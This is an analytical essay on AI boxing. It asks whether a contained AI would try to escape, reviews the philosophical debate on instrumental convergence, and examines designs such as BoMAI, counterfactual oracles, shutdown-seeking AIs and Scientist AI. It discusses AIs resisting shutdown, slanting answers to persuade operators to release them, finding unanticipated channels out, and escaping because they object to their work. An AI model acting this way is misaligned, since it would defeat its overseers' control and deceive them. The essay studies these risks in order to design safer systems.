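One conclusion people draw from the argument is that a boxed AI's motives must be benign. This requirement concerns the AI itself, so a laboratory that ended up with a benign AI by luck would meet it. The conclusion needs the premises that a useful box has a channel, that an AI searching for a way out would probably find one, and that whether it searches depends on its motives. It doesn't need a premise about what people know.

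"Benign" can mean two things here. In his advice about boxes, Yudkowsky wants an AI that has no motive to leave. In his TED talk, Bostrom wants one that would be safe even after it escaped, because it shares human values. An AI might have no motive to leave as long as the box suited it, but still be dangerous if somebody let it out.

*Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, the comment that quotes Bostrom's talk, reaches the same conclusion without mentioning leaks. It argues that even a perfect box wouldn't stop other people from building an unfriendly AI and releasing it on purpose or through carelessness, so people need to work out quickly how to build a friendly one. Another reader replied that this was a separate reason for wanting AIs with good values. Even if only one team in the world could build a superintelligence, the reader said, it would still be extremely unsafe for that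 team to build one and try to box it. The reply seems right, because careless rivals make boxing an incomplete policy but don't affect whether a particular box will contain its AI.

A stronger conclusion is that the builders must know that the AI's motives are benign. This conclusion requires the unstated premise about vouching, because a laboratory can have a harmless AI without any evidence that it is harmless. But it requires a weaker premise about the AI's abilities. A search for a way out doesn't have to be likely to succeed, as long as the builders can't show that it would fail. They then have no good grounds for trusting the box to hold an AI that searches, so they have to look for evidence that theirs doesn't.

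If "can't show" means "can't be certain", this argument could also rule out bank vaults, which banks use without being certain they have no weakness. The builders need to show only that the risk is acceptably low, and whether they can depends on the AI's ability. If the AI is clearly worse than its testers at finding holes, ordinary security testing may be enough, without investigating motives. The case for investigating motives gets stronger as the AI approaches the testers' ability, and much stronger once it surpasses them.

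The most modest conclusion is that nobody can judge how strong a box is without some view of the motives of the AI inside. It assumes that the box has a channel, that the builders can't show the box would withstand any search for a way out, and that the AI's motives affect how often and how hard it tries to escape. The calculation about attempts supports this conclusion directly. The conclusion doesn't require the motives to be benign. If the builders had good evidence that an AI would rarely try to escape, or would give up after a few failures, they might reasonably decide that the box was good enough.

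An engineer who doesn't know an AI's motives can assume that it is as hostile as possible and design the box for that case. If the resulting box is good enough, the builders can rely on it without knowing whether the AI is benign. So a person can accept that a box's strength depends on the AI's motives and still reject the claim that builders have to discover them.

A sealed and useless box is an exception to all three conclusions. If there is no channel, no search can succeed, so it doesn't matter whether the AI's motives are good or whether anyone knows them, and an engineer can judge the concrete without considering them. But this holds only if nobody ever inspects the AI. Bostrom imagines people who build a superintelligence in complete isolation just to study it, and he points out that they would break the isolation by looking, even if they looked only at its power consumption, its memory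 use, or the traces left after they shut it down. An AI that expected them to look could malfunction in whatever way made them most likely to switch it on again, or to build another with similar goals.

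## Why would a boxed AI try to get out?

The standard answer is that escaping would help an AI with almost any goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced systems would protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. In a talk that year, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that only plays chess. Like Bostrom's machine that calculates pi, the robot has to stay on to pursue its goal, and more resources would help it. Omohundro therefore expected the robot to stop people from unplugging it, to break into other machines and copy itself, and to steal.

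The example rests on an argument about consistency. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending money without ending up anywhere it likes better. Omohundro thought a system that could improve itself would find and remove flaws like this until it acted like a textbook economic agent that maximises a score. He added that such a system would treat barriers "as problems to solve". A box is also a barrier, although he was referring to barriers that stop a system from rewriting its own code.

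Bostrom extends the point beyond chess. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Neither version is about boxes in particular, so getting from convergence to escape requires the further assumption that the AI would find more of these useful things outside. Often it would. A copy on somebody else's server would survive if the operators deleted the original, and an AI whose goal concerns the outside world could do more about it from there. But an attempt to leave may fail, and the operators may delete an AI they catch trying. Bostrom allowed that people might arrange things so that cooperating was the best way for an AI to pursue its goals, but he worried that its behaviour would change as soon as the arrangement did.

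### Drawing the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a more exact method in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a system and its surroundings as a diagram in which each arrow stands for a causal influence. One node is the system's decision and another is its reward. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable when its decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect its reward.

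Formally, a system that is acting optimally has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if changing only that variable, to the value it would have had under a different decision, would change the expected reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The chain is necessary but doesn't guarantee the incentive, which also depends on the specific probabilities and rewards.

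Suppose a boxed AI answers a question worth one point, and an examiner marks it against a fixed key. A hundred more questions will follow, and the AI can expect to get 80 of them right if it stays in the box. The operators also read its answer, which may lead them to open the box and give it more computers. The AI can give a plain, correct answer, after which there is a 1% chance that they open the box, or a wrong answer slanted to get them to open it, which works 20% of the time.

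The diagram always has an arrow from the answer to the reward, through the examiner's mark, and an arrow from the answer to the state of the box. It also has an arrow from the state of the box to the reward if the extra computers would improve the AI's later score, but not if the AI would score the same 80 wherever it ran. The table gives the expected total for each answer.

| Effect of an open box on the later score | Plain answer | Slanted answer |
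|---|---|---|
| None (no arrow from box to reward) | 81 | 80 |
| 15 more correct answers | 81.15 | 83 |
| 4 more correct answers | 81.04 | 80.8 |

If no arrow runs from the box to the reward, the AI has no incentive to open the box, and the plain answer is better. The box may still open, because one time in a hundred the operators like the plain answer so much that they connect the AI to more machines. The definition deliberately leaves out side effects like this.

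Adding the arrow creates an incentive in both of the other rows, but it changes the AI's best answer in only one of them. Slanting the answer loses the AI one point and raises the chance of an open box by 19 percentage points, so slanting is the better choice only if an open box is worth more than about 5.3 points to the AI. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show that an incentive is possible without knowing the quantities, but can't compare the strength of one incentive with another. Much of the philosophers' dispute about convergence is over the difference between having a reason to do something and doing it.

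An earlier paper from the same group, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used a looser notion, the intervention incentive. A system has an intervention incentive over a variable if it would benefit from controlling that variable, whether or not it can. An AI in a sealed box might have an intervention incentive over the box, since more computers would raise its score, but no instrumental control incentive, since nothing it does can affect the box. That reassures the builders only if the diagram is complete. Everitt and colleagues mention a Super Mario game that a player can make run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves, a channel that the game's designers would probably not have drawn in a diagram. If builders overlook a channel out of a box, they also overlook the incentive that comes with it. So to rule out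 a motive with the diagram, they need the same complete list of channels that they would need to trust the barrier.

The 2019 paper also analyses a question-answerer that does its damage without leaving. Suppose people ask it about a company, and it gets its reward if its answer turns out to be correct. A respected system that predicts bankruptcy within a week may frighten investors into causing one. There is a chain of arrows from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system has an incentive to influence the world, even though nobody built it to do anything except predict. (Designers can cut the chain, for instance by never rewarding an answer that people have read.)

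### The objection that machines have no wants

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people project human ambition onto machines when they tell stories about them breaking free. In his view, intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, and having that skill does not give a machine a particular end, such as overthrowing its masters. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has similarly argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that a machine would have them only if somebody built them in.

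The usual reply accepts nearly all of this. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and he said he didn't care what the goal was or whether the system was a neural network or a theorem prover. Such a system needs no ambition, any more than Bostrom's taxpayers need a drive to file their returns. If it compares actions by their outcomes, it may select one that leads out of the box simply because that one scores higher. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, puts the general point in a sentence: an AI's goal just is whatever it acts towards achieving. (Omohundro didn't help his own side by comparing the chess robot to a human sociopath.)

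The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it does not cover every capable machine.

 

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask why superhuman game-playing programs pose no danger, and point out that a chess program has no information about the world beyond its 64 squares. Choosing actions by their outcomes leads a system to leave its box only if the box is part of the outcomes it compares. A version of LeCun's objection also still holds, because people choose what to train a machine for, and the reply to his objection does not show that they will choose something that makes leaving worthwhile.

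### What the theorems about power leave unproved

The philosopher David Thorstad, the most thorough critic of the convergence thesis, separates three claims that people often treat as one in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents would pursue those things far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

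An agent with several goals may decline a very useful means to one of them. Thorstad, for example, is sure that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even people who do pursue money rarely try to take over the world.

Thorstad disputes the broad claim that AIs will seize power from humanity. The argument about boxes needs only the narrower claim that a boxed AI would have a motive to leave and would sometimes act on it. That is still a form of Goal Pursuit, so the bank example counts against it to some extent. But leaving a box can be much less serious than robbery, and many people who would never rob a bank will cut across a neighbour's lawn when they are late. Fetching a missing file from a forbidden server may be more like crossing the lawn, and an AI with scruples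 strong enough to keep it from causing a catastrophe may still do it.

Several researchers have tried to prove a version of convergence mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which counts how many possible goals make each choice the best one. For example, suppose an AI can either stay in its box, where it can bring about one of two outcomes, or leave and choose from eight others. Of all the possible rankings of the ten outcomes, 80% have an outcome outside the box at the top, so leaving is best under most rankings. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for agents that collect rewards over time. Roughly, if the possible futures that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of those that follow another, then the first choice is optimal under at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards as the second. Being shut down is a single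 state that leads nowhere else, so staying on is optimal under most shufflings.

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that some of the theorems show that agents will keep their options open and continue operating, but not that they will seek power. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. This is a serious gap in an argument for catastrophe, but it does little to weaken the narrow claim that a boxed AI might try to get out, since keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown are two of the main reasons it might have for leaving.

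Two of Thorstad's other objections do apply to the narrow claim. In one, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shufflings of the rewards favour going there. Anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast must then accept that most AIs would choose Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to fix. One could reply that a clever AI would see these states as much the same, but the theorem depends on counting them separately.

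The number of possible outcomes inside and outside a box is poor evidence about whether an AI will choose to stay. Adding a million trivial outcomes to the box, such as a million kinds of sheep, would make the count favour staying. That shouldn't reassure anyone, because an AI that needs faster computers has no use for those outcomes.

Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rob old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options doesn't make that more likely. Judging whether an AI is likely to have goals that favour leaving requires knowing how its training produces goals, and the theorem doesn't model training. The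 2024 paper calls this designer neutrality. The theorem describes what would happen if nobody exercised any judgment in building the AI.

This seems right, and it applies to boxes as much as to world domination, so the theorem is not a reason to expect escape by default. The argument also gives no reason to expect an AI to stay in its box, because training can produce goals that nobody chose. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, when keys were plentiful, collected the keys and ignored the chests. He thinks broadly trained language models are much less prone to this, and reports that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours for the sake of research. That is some evidence that the model understands the moral point, but weaker evidence of how it would act, since it only had to answer a question and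 giving everyone tumours is unusually easy to refuse.

An older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares bears on the common idea of giving the AI a goal that concerns only the inside of its box. In their model, as Thorstad explains it, the universe consists of regions and the agent moves resources between them. The agent prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if it can use the resources better elsewhere. An AI that cared only about its box would be indifferent to everything outside, so it might take electricity from outside to serve its goal inside. Thorstad replies that such models assume an agent with hardly any moral understanding or motivation, and that anyone who expects a superintelligence to be like that needs to argue for it. He also finds it odd to credit an agent with the wisdom to overpower humanity while modelling its mind with tools too simple for human psychology.

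Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests instrumental convergence on more favourable terms and finds partial support for it. Using decision theory, Gallow shows that even an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has. The tendency to keep its desires gives a boxed AI some reason to escape if its operators plan to retrain it. The tendency to leave less to chance could favour either staying or escaping, because the operators may change their minds about the AI's future, but the outcome of an escape attempt is also uncertain.

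### Does leaving promote the goal?

Thorstad mostly grants that power would be useful to AIs but questions whether they would pursue it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether it would be useful. Philosophers commonly say that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom appears to think that an action promotes a goal by making the agent more likely to achieve it, but this account needs a baseline against which to compare that likelihood.

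One candidate for the baseline is the probability of achieving the goal just before the agent acts. Sharadin tests this on Artie, an academic who wants tenure. Artie has an 88% chance of publishing regularly, which would give a 95% chance of tenure, and a 10% chance of publishing occasionally, which would give a 75% chance of tenure. There is also a 2% chance that Artie will publish nothing and have almost no chance of tenure. Artie's overall chance of tenure beforehand is therefore about 91%. By that measure, publishing occasionally works against getting tenure, because it lowers the chance to 75%. Sharadin calls this absurd and finds similar problems with other baselines. He concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

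Instrumental convergence is much less alarming once we specify which alternatives are being compared. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he will do better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. That is no reason to avoid Brett, because he will hardly ever have to choose between the two. Sharadin grants that acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but thinks an AI would rarely face that choice, and that people could make sure it didn't by guaranteeing every AI a basic income. The dangerous claim is that extreme resources would promote almost any goal better than moderate ones, and that is false for a great many goals. If you want a stick of gum from the corner shop, a million dollars will serve you no better than one. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's conclusion also fails on the main rival account of promotion, on which an action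 promotes a goal by making the world fit it more closely.

The narrow claim requires comparing leaving the box with staying in it. Brett's objection doesn't apply here, because a boxed AI faces this choice for as long as it runs, and its builders created the choice. The stick of gum example is more relevant. An AI that has to name the capital of France would gain nothing from a second data centre, but one that has to compute as many digits of pi as possible could use every computer it reached. So convergence on leaving is far from universal, and depends on whether the box already holds enough for the task. The equivalent of Sharadin's basic income would be a generous supply of computing power.

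A defender of convergence can answer that hardly any task is certain to succeed. The AI might have made a mistake, or somebody might switch it off halfway through, so extra resources could raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%. If any increase in that chance counts as promoting the goal, nearly every goal gives the AI some reason to leave. But Sharadin thinks such reasons will usually be extremely weak, and a small risk of deletion would outweigh them. This is the case in the bottom row of the table, where the AI has an incentive to open the box but does better by leaving it shut.

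### Could an AI be clever enough to leave and never question its goal?

Müller and Cannon make a different objection, that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The case combines the claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims, but argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, while getting out of human control would take general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back and ask what the problem is. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may realise that it is better to lose this battle to win the war.

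Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go machine. People who warn about AI expect it to work out that it cannot win at Go if somebody turns it off, and perhaps that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to work out that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why the machine could do the first kind of reasoning but not the second. If it can think beyond the game enough to notice its off switch, it should also be able to notice that its goal is silly.

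Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. A superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but its only standard for judging that goal is the goal itself. If an AI that maximises paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems, it will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will nearly always stay as it is. Häggström answers the claim that the Go machine can't reach certain thoughts by distinguishing between considering a proposition and accepting it. A more intelligent mind can consider the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to accept it. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", the machine will consider the proposition that keeping promises is better than breaking them, and correctly reject it.

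Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offer it a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would then rewrite its own goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Häggström also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

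Who is right in this exchange matters less for a boxed AI than one might expect. Müller and Cannon's Go machine would have to make an enormous leap from reasoning about the board to reasoning about the building it sits in. An AI that writes software inside a sandbox already works with permissions, networks and servers, so it could treat the sandbox as another fault to fix without ever developing general intelligence. Müller and Cannon themselves allow for degrees between instrumental and general intelligence, and accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly.

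Even if they were right that a cleverer AI would examine its goals, that would be little comfort, because there might be no moral truth that favours keeping the AI in the box.

### Motives that need no convergence

An AI might try to get out because it objects to what it is doing. Suppose developers train a system to care about people's welfare, then have it work inside a box on something it judges will hurt them. It may try to alert somebody outside, or refuse to continue and look for a way to stop the project. This motive doesn't depend on a desire for resources or survival, and it might be strongest in a system whose values people would otherwise admire. Developers who are convinced that their AI is benevolent would therefore also need to know what it thinks of their plans before concluding that it will stay in the box.

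Imitation could also lead an AI to try to escape, without any judgment about consequences. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, including prison breaks, slave narratives and many stories about computers that turn on their makers. A model playing a captive may produce the captive's next move, and if the model controls a computer, that move is a real command. An incentive diagram would miss this, because it describes a system that picks the action with the highest reward, and a model playing a role may do something that gains it nothing. Knowing this doesn't make the remedy obvious, because the training text also includes Socrates, who turned down an offer to get him out of prison before his execution, and many people who kept a promise at great personal sacrifice. Which character a model plays depends on its training and its situation, and builders can influence both.

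An AI with everything it needs for its work has little reason to leave, but the box itself can give it one by taking some of those things away. In the worked example, the arrow from the box to the reward exists only because the AI does worse inside the box. Threats can also give an AI a reason to leave. If the operators announce that they will delete it on Friday regardless of how it behaves, they can no longer deter it on Thursday by threatening to delete it.

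The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein build on the idea that control leads to conflict to argue for giving AIs rights. They model people and AIs with different goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and the opponent gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 point instead of 3. Under present law an AI can't own anything or make a binding agreement, so it has little to lose from a fight. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs hold property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that both sides would profit from years of trade.

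If trade raised the value of peace from 3 points to 5, attacking a peaceful partner would no longer be the better choice. Attacking would still be better against a partner who was about to attack, since it would score 1 point instead of 0, so the rights would help only if each side expected the other to respect them. They would also do little to restrain an AI so powerful that it could take more than it could earn. The proposal is also hard to combine with boxing, because an AI that signs contracts and spends money is already acting on the outside world.

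Even so, the proposal makes the narrow claim more plausible in one respect, because it doesn't require the AI to want power. The AI needs only a goal it can't pursue inside the box and no permitted way to bargain for better terms. Tightening the box makes escape harder but also gives such an AI more reason to try. A bargain might be irrelevant to an AI that is merely playing a captive. More computing power would satisfy the machine that calculates pi, at least for a while, but would do nothing for one that objects to its work.

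## Can an AI be built that has no reason to leave its box?

Builders might not need to discover an AI's motives if they could choose them. Several researchers have tried to design systems that would gain nothing by leaving their box, so that people could infer the motives from the design. In terms of incentive diagrams, most of these designs remove an arrow on the path from leaving the box to the reward.

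A design like this may make the AI much less useful, and the problem may reappear in another form. Yudkowsky has warned that when designers block one undesirable plan, an AI with the same goal will tend to choose the most similar plan they didn't block, which he calls the nearest unblocked strategy. Engineers also train today's models instead of writing goals into them, so a design may describe a system that nobody knows how to make.

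### An agent whose reward stops at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to open the room's only door, but the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

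The agent picks actions that maximise its reward in the current episode and ignores later episodes. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator has been giving 0.8 points a step. If the agent persuades the operator at step 40 to leave and build it a data centre, it loses the 48 points it would have earned over the remaining 60 steps. The data centre earns it nothing in return, because it wouldn't exist until a later episode. Since nothing in the outside world can affect the current episode's reward, the agent has no instrumental control incentive over anything beyond the room.

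In this design, the box and the agent's lack of motive depend on each other. The agent has no reason to influence the outside world only as long as nothing gets out of the room during an episode. If it could send a radio signal at step 40, somebody outside might be able to change its reward at step 90, and the incentive would return. Cohen and colleagues propose a room that blocks every known way for information to travel, but this doesn't address Bostrom's worry about unknown ones.

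The agent has to learn how all of this works from experience. It weighs a huge set of candidate programs called world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get, and adopts the most probable one at the start of each episode. It lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode when it expects to learn enough from that. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero, and that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

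The argument has a gap because the agent has to learn its model of the world. Two models may have predicted every reward so far equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator types. In the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two models agree as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, but the agent's best action can differ between them. Under the second, the agent might do best by tricking the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that later changes the stored number. The agent would then be trying to influence the outside world because it was mistaken about its reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with the correct arrows doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent acts on its own model of the world.

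They try to close the gap by making the wrong models improbable from the start. Each model is a program with limited memory for predicting what happens during an episode and unlimited memory for calculations between episodes. If the outside world stands still in a model until the door opens, the program can compute outside events between episodes. But if the current reward depends on those events, the program has to compute them during the episode, which takes more of the limited memory. For every extra unit of that memory, the agent's initial confidence in the model is multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1.

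Suppose the correct model needs 1,000 units and the tampering model needs 1,010. Other things being equal, the correct model starts out 1,024 times as probable if β is one half, and ten billion times as probable if β is one tenth. Experience can't reverse this lead while the two models predict the same rewards.

Cohen and colleagues' main safety theorem is about "benign" world-models, in which the reward for an episode doesn't depend on any outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. They prove that the probability of the agent eventually planning only with benign models approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

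The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's candidates, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the correct one. The memory assumption is plausible, since tracking a room and its surroundings should take more memory than tracking the room alone, but nobody has proved it. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence on a public leaderboard of programs that learn simple control tasks. For each task, they picked the smallest network that scored above the median. A task with two variables needed a layer of 20 artificial neurons, while the harder of two walking tasks with 24 variables needed 1,600. They present this evidence as preliminary, and it doesn't compare models of one room with and without the world around it.

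The guarantee also holds only "from some episode onwards". The theorem puts no limit on how many episodes come first and provides no way to tell when the agent has become safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Making β smaller also has a drawback, because it initially favors crude models over the correct one. An agent with β at one tenth would need more than three times as much evidence to give up an oversimplified model as an agent with β at one half.

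The design is also less useful than it first appears, because the operator has to decide the reward before leaving the room. The agent therefore earns points for answers that sound right, whether or not they are. If an operator with chest pains asks whether to go to hospital, a truthful "yes" would end the episode, so the agent could earn more points by reassuring them with a "no". Cohen and colleagues suggest holding further episodes in which the agent earns its reward by arguing that its earlier proposal will fail, so that the operators gradually become better judges.

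This design works only if the operator leaves the room with sound judgment, so Yudkowsky's warning has some force here. The design removes the AI's incentive to control the world but not its incentive to control the operator, who awards its points. Cohen and colleagues consider whether the AI might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets full marks, and reply that the operator could defeat any such threat by doing nothing after leaving. That is a good answer to blackmail, but persuasion is harder to deal with, because an operator who leaves with a false belief doesn't know there is anything to refrain from doing. Any resulting harm would be a side effect, so it would probably be much less serious than harm a superintelligence had planned.

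### An oracle that scores points only when nobody reads its answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which at least one answer the oracle could give will get it released, and release brings the highest possible reward. If people always switched the oracle off before reading its answer and gave it no reward, it would have no reason to give an answer that gets it released, but also no reason to give a helpful one.

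Their solution is to erase a few answers at random before anyone sees them. When an answer is erased, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read what it wrote. The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if it isn't, F is the quantity the oracle has to predict, and o is its answer. S is a proper scoring rule, such as negative squared error, under which a forecaster does best by reporting the value it really expects. The oracle maximises its reward by predicting what F would be if nobody read the answer.

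Suppose the system erases one answer in a hundred and scores only the erased answers. An accurate answer would score 1 point, and an answer slanted to get the oracle released would score 0.2. The expected rewards are 0.01 and 0.002. Rare scoring shrinks both by the same factor, so the accurate answer is still better. A slanted answer's effect on readers doesn't change the reward, because no one reads the answers that are scored.

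Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle using a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions could have answered 10.5, and publishing that answer would have raised the profit to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when they were published, as intended. But the network had no way to escape and no reward for trying, so the experiment tested its forecasting but not its safety.

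The oracle learns only from erasures, so in the example above it learns nothing from 99 questions out of 100. Its questions must also be limited to things that a machine can check later. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment whenever the system erases the answer. The oracle's forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them, which is a drawback for predicting share prices but suits warnings, where people want to know what will go wrong if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so users wouldn't lose any real answers.

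The blocked incentive could reappear in the scoring system, which still processes the answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke have to assume that the oracle can't manipulate this system. The incentive could also return if people respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, because the first oracle would no longer be predicting a world in which nobody reads an answer. The design covers only answers that persuade people and assumes that the rest of the box is perfect.

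The same paper describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a list of answers that its users consider safe. This limits what the oracle can do but does not change its motive. It would still give the answer that gets it released if that answer were on the list.

### An AI that would rather be switched off

A different approach gives the AI a reason to leave its box but makes leaving harmless. In the 2026 conference paper *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal. If it can't get itself shut down, it pursues its secondary goal of doing what its users ask.

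The AI sits inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The engineers make the outer one as strong as they can, and the inner one just weak enough that any AI with worrying abilities could break out of it. Between the two is a button that shuts the AI down. An AI that can't reach the button has no better option than to work for its users, while a more capable one breaks out of the inner sandbox and uses the button to shut itself down. If the engineers worry that an AI might gain free access to the web, perhaps by manipulating somebody, they could set up a page that triggers a shutdown when anyone visits it, and give the AI the address. Getting one person to open a web page should be easier than almost anything dangerous the AI could do with that person's help.

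So the AI still gets its reward by leaving, but the reward comes from a button just outside the first wall, and the AI is no longer running once it has pressed the button. Conitzer describes this as a tripwire that the AI is eager to set off. A hostile AI would have a reason to hide its abilities from an ordinary tripwire, but this AI has no such reason. Under the non-adversarial principle, designers should not run a search for ways out at all. This AI searches constantly, but its operators are happy for it to succeed.

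Conitzer sketches a proof that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous AI, given four assumptions. First, every dangerous combination of abilities must lie above some weaker combination that is enough to open the inner sandbox. Second, developers must test an AI that falls between the two before they build anything stronger. Third, that AI must actually break out and press the button at once. Fourth, the developers must then stop building stronger AIs. Conitzer accepts that these assumptions are demanding, and presents the proof mainly to show what has to go right. The last assumption depends on how people behave, and a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, much like Bostrom's impatient managers.

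An AI like this might waste its time trying to reach the button. Conitzer thinks designers could set things up so that the AI does better by giving up after a short while and getting on with its work. A worse possibility is that people come to depend on the AI, and years later it reaches the button.

Yudkowsky's warning is a bigger problem for this design than for the others, because the AI would now pursue shutdown by any available means. It might blow up the world to shut itself down, or first create other AIs to make sure it stays off. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about an AI that wants to stay in its box. Conitzer suggests making the goal more exact, so that the AI has to shut down by pressing the button, quickly and without affecting much else. But then the designers again have to describe precisely what they want, which is the difficulty that a simple goal like shutdown was meant to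 avoid.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposes building an AI without goals. The paper divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, and argues that an AI needs all three to escape human control. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would be highly intelligent, but its only actions would be to report probabilities. One part would devise theories that explain the data, and another would use them to estimate how likely a given statement is to be true.

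On this account, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning. A program trained to estimate accurately the probability that a photo shows a cat has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its designers counted mistakes about cats twice. Given the data and some starting assumptions, every question has one correct probability. An ideal Scientist AI would always report that probability, so it would have no freedom to slant its answers.

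*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal safety argument that depends on two features of training. The first is a way of rewriting the training text. If a website claims that a pill cures baldness, the rewritten text records only that the website made the claim, and the system has to estimate separately whether it is true. This is supposed to keep the system from imitating people. It would treat a novel about a prison break as evidence of what novelists write, instead of an example to follow.

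The second feature, consequence invariance, means that training uses a fixed set of data and nothing that happens after people start using the predictor can reward it or help select it. The predictor's effects on the outside world therefore can't influence its training. A predictor whose answers got it onto a bigger computer would score no better in training than one that stayed where it was. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the AI inside the box so that it never develops preferences.

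Their theorem shows that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Before training, the share of possible predictors that are dangerous can differ at each score on the training objective. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply it. Nobody has measured C or R, but if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

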